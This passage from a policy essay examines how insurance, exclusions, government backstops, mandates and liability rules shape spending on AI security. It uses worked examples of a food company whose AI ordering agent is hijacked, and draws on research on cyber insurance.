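A company that cannot buy the cover it wants can set up its own insurer, called a captive. The captive can write a policy without exclusions for jailbreaks or state attacks, collect premiums in years with few claims and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the largest losses. A captive suits a big developer with steady profits. It would not have saved the food company, because a captive funded from $20 million of net assets cannot pay a $40 million loss, and reinsurers have their own exclusions.

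Companies can also pool their money in a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American law provides for a version that covers liability risks, called a risk retention group. Members set the entry conditions and can inspect one another, which helps when outside insurers know too little to set a price. Leung and colleagues think such groups are plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways.

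Members' similar use of AI is also a mutual's weakness, because one attack can hit them all at once. Suppose 100 companies that use the same model each pay $1 million into a mutual, and an attacker finds a prompt that hijacks every copy. If each company loses $20 million, the claims come to $2 billion but the mutual has only $100 million, so each member gets back just the $1 million it paid in.

A commercial insurer has the same problem on a larger scale. It can spread hurricane risk by insuring buildings in both Florida and Japan, but a shop in Osaka and a clinic in Tampa may use the same AI model, so one failure could affect both. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses building up this way across many insured companies. Trout and colleagues, in a report led by AIUC, advise insurers to exclude failures at model suppliers, so a buyer should ask whether AIUC's own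 policies do. That exclusion could remove cover in the year when many customers need it.

Insurers sometimes pass their largest risks to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined event happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. There is no agreed equivalent measure for AI. A bond that paid out when a supplier was offline for 48 hours would pay nothing if an attacker had poisoned a drug-dose checker, because that system would stay online while giving wrong answers.

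Trout and colleagues also suggest a mutual insurer for AI developers. It would have too few members for losses to even out across them. It might work like the arrangement for American nuclear plants, whose operators must all contribute after a serious accident at any one of them. That raises far more money than annual premiums could, but members would have to trust their competitors' safety work enough to pay when it fails.

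The deployer can reduce the correlation by keeping a second supplier ready. This protects it well against an outage or a poisoned model if it has tested switching over, but less well against a jailbreak that works on several suppliers' models.

### When the government shares the loss

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and building projects stalled. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. Insurers must offer the cover to business customers, who can decline it.

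The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the event as an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and it must cause more than $5 million of insured losses. The damage must occur in the United States, with a few exceptions such as attacks on American aircraft. The attackers must have been trying to coerce the American population or to influence the government by coercion. No court can review the decision. The Treasury did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

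The sharing starts only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the Act covers. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until combined payments by the government and insurers reach $100 billion for the year. For example, an insurer with $2 billion of such premiums and $1 billion of claims would pay the first $400 million, and the government would pay $480 million of the remaining $600 million. Under the 2019 renewal, the programme runs until 31 December 2027.

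The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme includes standalone cyber policies. But the programme leaves out burglary and theft insurance and most professional liability insurance, so a crime policy or an errors and omissions policy would probably not qualify.

A covert attack by a state doesn't fit the definition of terrorism well. Suppose a hostile government poisons the dose checker that most American hospitals use, and patients die. The attack is dangerous to life, but a government that hides its role and makes no demand is not obviously coercing anybody. It may only want to cause harm or test a weapon. Theft of a developer's model weights fits the definition even less well. The group Handala would be easier to describe as coercive, because it publicly claimed the Stryker attack as retaliation.

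The Act excludes acts committed in the course of war only if Congress has declared the war, which is a much narrower exclusion than insurers use in their own policies. But the programme reimburses insurers only for claims they owe. If the hospital's cyber policy excludes state operations that badly harm a country, the insurer owes nothing and the government reimburses nothing. Attacks severe enough to need federal money are also the most likely to fall within that exclusion.

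A backstop for AI would therefore need its own trigger, based on the size of the loss and the system that failed, without requiring proof of motive. In 2022 the Treasury asked for public comments on a federal backstop for catastrophic cyber losses. In 2026, Trout and colleagues proposed government backstops for the most extreme AI losses, alongside the developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds. They also want the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps run the terrorism programme, to model AI catastrophes. They warn that a disaster causing about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew as they did in 2001. That is their worst case, and AIUC would benefit from a larger market for AI cover.

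Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to be the last of six possible arrangements to appear. It has the most capacity to absorb a huge loss, but no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. The researchers expect insurers to act sooner by setting lower limits for losses from shared models and excluding failures at a supplier, which would leave deployers with more uninsured losses in the meantime.

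## How the gaps change spending on security

An uninsured company has a strong reason to prevent attacks, because it will pay for the damage itself. An insured company has a weaker one, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Some exclusions therefore make companies more careful, but the food company's $40 million attack shows that others do not.

### Who would buy the control?

Suppose the attack has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year. For $500,000 a year, the company could have staff check every new payee and unusual order before its AI agent acts, which would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The checks would prevent an average of $800,000 of losses a year (2 per cent of $40 million), more than they cost. But the company would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. The table shows how much each party would save.

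| $ million a year | Company | Insurers | Developer | Restaurants | Does the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang's attack, insured | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | No |
| State's attack, excluded, rich company | 0.76 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | Yes |
| State's attack, excluded, company with $20 million | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 | No |
| Jailbreak, company with $20 million | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | No |

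After the gang's attack, the company bears only $13 million of the loss, so the check would save it $260,000 a year. That is less than the check costs, so the company declines to buy it. The check would save the insurer $500,000 a year. If the insurer cuts premiums by at least $240,000 for customers that have the check, the company will buy it, and the insurer will still gain as long as the cut is below $500,000.

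If the policy excludes all state attacks, a rich company would bear $38 million. The check saves it $760,000, so it buys the check even without a discount, as an exclusion is supposed to encourage. The food company has only $20 million to lose, so the check saves it $400,000 and it doesn't buy. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. It has little financial reason to prevent the harm it can't pay for. The restaurants would gain from the check but have no say in the decision. The insurer has no reason to offer a discount, because it doesn't pay for these attacks.

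The effect is weaker still because a company doesn't know in advance who will attack it. Even the rich company would buy the check only if it expected at least about half of such attacks to come from states. If it expected most of them to come from criminals, it would behave much like an insured company.

An exclusion that depends on who the attacker is also doesn't reward precautions. The check stops a gang and an intelligence service equally well, but the company loses its cover after a state's attack whether or not it had the check. A policy that paid only if the check was in place would reward the company for having it. Without the check, the food company would face a 4 per cent chance of losing its $20 million, or $800,000 a year on average. With the check, it would face a 2 per cent chance of losing $13 million, or $260,000. The $540,000 difference is just enough to make the check worth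 buying. But if staff skipped the check one week and the attack succeeded, the restaurants could go $18 million short, as they do after the state's attack.

The developer's incentive is weaker still. Suppose it has 100 customers like the food company, and spending $10 million a year on its model would halve the chance of an attack on each of them, preventing $80 million of expected losses a year. Because its contracts cap its liability at $2 million per customer, the developer itself would save only $40,000 on each, or $4 million in all, so it doesn't spend the money.

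In theory the developer could charge each customer an extra $100,000, which even the insured food company would pay to save $260,000. But customers can't easily verify that a model has become half as likely to obey a hidden instruction, and a rival without the improvement could charge less. If the attack hurts strangers, as with the sabotaged vans, customers have little reason to pay extra.

These sums leave out some reasons to be careful. Managers lose their jobs if the company fails, and a company that survives may lose customers. The food company might therefore buy the check even though the check saves only $400,000. But people often ignore a 4 per cent risk until something happens.

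### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI insurance makes companies more careful, so the best evidence comes from cyber insurance. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding that market. The hope was that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but insurers largely failed to reward good security.

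Early pricing formulas support them. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate, and some adjusted it for revenue or industry. Only the more sophisticated policies took account of the customer's security, according to a passage that Schneier (2017) quotes in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*. The study covered 235 filings, and 45 per cent of the pricing formulas ignored security altogether, according to Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*

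Woods and Moore also interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's, who gave discounts based on a general impression of a customer's security and could not say what any single control was worth. Large customers often answered questions by phone instead of filling in a form, and some questions went unanswered. Brokers steered applicants towards the insurers with the least demanding forms.

Woods and Moore concluded that most controls cost far more than they save in premiums. One reason may be that a control often saves the insurer too little to fund a useful discount. If the food company had the typical $1 million limit instead of $25 million, the check would save its insurer only $20,000 a year, too little to fund a useful discount on a $500,000 control. Woods and Moore add that a discount for controls a customer already has is not the same as an incentive to add new ones. They compare using such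 discounts as an incentive to trying to encourage further education by selling students cheap cinema tickets.

This evidence predates a surge in ransomware claims that led insurers to raise premiums sharply. Romanosky and colleagues studied policies from 2007 to 2017, and Woods and Moore published in 2019. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurers have since agreed on requiring certain controls, such as multifactor authentication, and now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, states that companies adopted multifactor authentication much faster after insurers began to require it.

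Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers pay out an average of 29 per cent of their premiums in claims, and partly credit the security controls that insurers require of customers. This is weak evidence that the controls prevented attacks, because an insurer can also lower that percentage by choosing safer customers or charging more. Schwarcz and Wolff were still arguing in 2025 that most insurers price cyber cover by revenue and industry.

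*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a working paper, compared the insurance of large and medium-sized American listed companies with measurements of their security from October 2022 to October 2023. The measurements came from SecurityScorecard, which grades companies on such things as how quickly they install patches. Companies with cyber insurance tended to be riskier and suffered more attacks, and the paper concludes that they were buying insurance in place of better defences. That fits moral hazard, but companies with poor security may also be keener to buy insurance. A single year of data makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

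The evidence on what happens after an attack is more favorable. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, an economic model, finds that insurance usually reduces spending on prevention but increases efforts to limit the damage. All nine underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed thought that the services insurers provide after an incident reduce losses. If an experienced team reopened the food company's ordering system after one week instead of three, the company would lose about $9 million less trade.

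In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh argues that the services insurers offer to prevent attacks are "largely symbolic" because they reassure customers and the public without improving security. He draws on interviews, observation and industry documents, which are better for showing how insurers work than for counting the attacks they prevented.

Insurers seem to have been poor at rewarding security with lower premiums, and somewhat better at requiring a few controls they could check. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because some useful precautions, such as human approval of large payments, are easy to check. But existing checklists will not be enough. Kenneally compared 11 controls that cyber insurers commonly require with 15 threats to or from AI systems, and estimated that the controls leave about 78 per cent of the risk unaddressed. This figure rests on expert judgement, because there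 is little claims data to test it.

### When insurers regulate well

Trout accepts much of the sceptics' case but still thinks insurers could make AI safer. He works for the AI insurer AIUC, but says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

In Trout's framework, insurance improves safety only if the insurer's risk control outweighs the moral hazard that the insurance creates. This is most likely when companies were taking too little care before they were insured. The food company, for instance, ignores the $18 million it could never pay, but an insurer that owed the full amount would take it into account.

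A company may also take too little care because others get much of the benefit. Trout's example is a fire-resistant house, which protects the neighbors too. The owner doesn't count the neighbors' benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the street counts it. Similarly, an AI developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors. Trout expects insurers to help less when the losses are small or fall on the product's own buyers, who can choose a safer product. He expects them to help most with rare disasters that harm outsiders.

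Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will assess the safety of each customer's AI system. The little data available on AI losses goes out of date quickly, and attackers change their methods. Testing each system takes expertise that most insurers lack, and money that insurers competing for a growing market will not want to spend. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to price AI cover by size and industry, so customers will not lower their premiums by making their systems safer.

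Trout replies that even crude prices discourage risky activity. If the food company's insurer can't tell whether a customer checks its payments, it might charge every such customer about $1 million a year for the $25 million limit (4 per cent of $25 million), before its own costs. That price gives the company no reason to buy the check, but it may lead the company to drop the agent or use it for 200 restaurants instead of 400. This is a fair point, but it applies only to losses that the insurer knowingly covers. Insurers charge nothing for AI risks they don't realise they cover, or for state attacks they exclude.

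Trout's best example is nuclear power. Insurers estimated early on that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' figure was roughly right, even though they had very little data. Insurers also inspect plants, and Trout credits these inspections with part of the industry's improved safety.

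The comparison with the nuclear industry suits AI developers much better than deployers. Few companies run nuclear plants or build the most advanced models, so an insurer can get to know each one well. The thousands of wholesalers, clinics and pharmacies that adapt those models are more like the customers of cyber insurers. Trout's proposal covers only the catastrophic risks of a few large developers, so he and the sceptics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Even then, an insurer would have the incentive he describes only if its policy covered attacks by states, because a state might well cause the disaster.

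### Saving money without improving security

Exclusions can also give a company a financial reason to act in ways that don't prevent attacks. If the food company's policy excludes every state attack, the company has little reason to pay investigators to identify the attacker, or to help the police do so, because it would lose the $25 million payout if a state were proved responsible.

Nobody appears to have measured how often companies avoid attribution for this reason. The nearest evidence is about whether lawyers want investigators to write reports, and it comes from interviews with 69 people who deal with cyber-attacks, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator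 estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups".

The lawyers worry that victims will obtain the report and use it in a lawsuit. American law protects some documents prepared for legal advice or litigation, but a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One made lawyers less confident that this protection covers investigators' reports. One lawyer said that about 75 per cent of his cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most 25 per cent did afterwards. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig to give important updates by phone where possible, because people can easily forward emails.

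Lawyers' advice after an attack may help the client's defence, but it is bad for security. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and refused to give written material to insurers or the police. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds that lawyers' procedures slow the response to an attack. Interviews can't establish how common these practices are across all companies, but the interviewees included lawyers from 70 per cent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

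Insurers helped create this problem. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study in which the average company that suffered a data breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach. Lawyers who prevent lawsuits can therefore save an insurer a lot of money, even if the customer's systems become no more secure. But the insurer then loses the information it needs to work out which security controls prevent attacks.

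The same habit could hurt a company whose AI system was attacked, because the company may need a written account to prove its claim. The habit also conflicts with the forensic report that Trout and colleagues want before large settlements. Schwarcz and colleagues note that no court has squarely decided whether a company can share a protected report with its cyber insurer without losing the protection.

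Developers can save money by lowering the liability caps in their contracts. With 100 customers, a 4 per cent chance of an attack on each and a $2 million cap, the developer in the example expects to pay $8 million a year. The $10 million improvement to its model would reduce that to $4 million. Cutting the cap to $1 million would achieve the same reduction with a few hours of legal work.

Customers may object, but small ones can rarely negotiate. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that American courts stopped manufacturers of physical goods from disclaiming responsibility in this way but still let software companies do it. CSIS describes the result as risk passing from developers to deployers and then to consumers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms fit that description, but they aren't evidence that either company has neglected its safeguards as a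 result.

### Mandates, premium credits and liability

Governments could require companies to buy insurance, as they do for drivers. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. If the food company had to insure the whole $38 million that the developer doesn't pay, the payment check would save its insurer $760,000 a year, and the insurer would gain by insisting on it. The restaurants would also receive their money. But the law would have to limit exclusions. Otherwise the company could comply by buying a policy that left the restaurants $18 million short after an attack by a nation state.

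A mandate also works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. Specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million per customer, and CSIS reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million in total. If insurers won't sell enough cover, a mandate effectively bans the companies that can't get it. CSIS acknowledges that giving this power to private firms that don't answer to the public is uncomfortable, but argues that legislation on new technology is often impossible to pass or out of date by the time it passes.

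Trout warns against a broad insurance mandate that concentrates on routine losses. He prefers a narrow one that covers developers' catastrophic risks and bars them from using captives, because an insurer owned by the developer is not an independent check on it. He would first encourage developers to form a mutual. If they didn't, the government could make insurers share the risk through a joint company, which is how American nuclear plants get part of their cover.

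Premium credits need no legislation. The food company and its cyber insurer together save $760,000 a year from a check that costs $500,000, which leaves up to $260,000 a year to pay for testing that the check works. Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on such tests, including simulated attacks. But insurers usually offer discounts only when a customer buys or renews a policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) proposes selling insurance together with security services, so that customers could earn a rebate when they adopt a new control.

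Credits work well for companies like the food company, which has a high limit and a loss that its policy covers. They do little under a $1 million limit and nothing for an excluded attack, because the insurer has no saving to share.

A credit or a mandate for deployers gives the developer little reason to improve its model, but higher liability would give it one. In the example, a liability cap of $5 million per customer would be enough to make the $10 million improvement pay for itself. Courts or legislatures would have to raise the developer's liability to strangers, who are not bound by the contract. A company that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless they are liable for them.

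Higher liability has limits too. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the damages would bankrupt a developer and exhaust its insurance, the threat of a larger award adds no incentive. To get around this, it proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Liability alone also does not solve the shortage of safety research that benefits the whole industry, according to a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

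The law scholar Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection to strict liability, in an abstract that LexBlog reproduces. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if companies must insure the same injuries, customers pay for that coverage a second time through higher prices. The argument is strong when the losses are hospital bills, but weak for the restaurants, which may have no insurance against a hijacked agent.

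Liability that depends on carelessness also encourages lawyers to keep evidence of carelessness out of writing. Trout favors liability without fault for catastrophes partly for this reason, and partly so that insurers concentrate on preventing harm instead of disputing blame. His example is American laws that made employers responsible for injuries at work. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery probably contributed too.

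The sceptics want direct regulation instead. Schwarcz and Wolff propose that governments require companies to report harm from AI and to audit and test their systems. Trout also supports disclosure rules, because insurers can't price risks they have no information about. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a compromise for cyber-attacks that would also suit AI. The law would keep investigators' work confidential even if no lawyer was involved, but companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence. The food company could then get written advice on how to fix its agent without having to hand it to the restaurants' lawyers, who would still learn how the attack happened.
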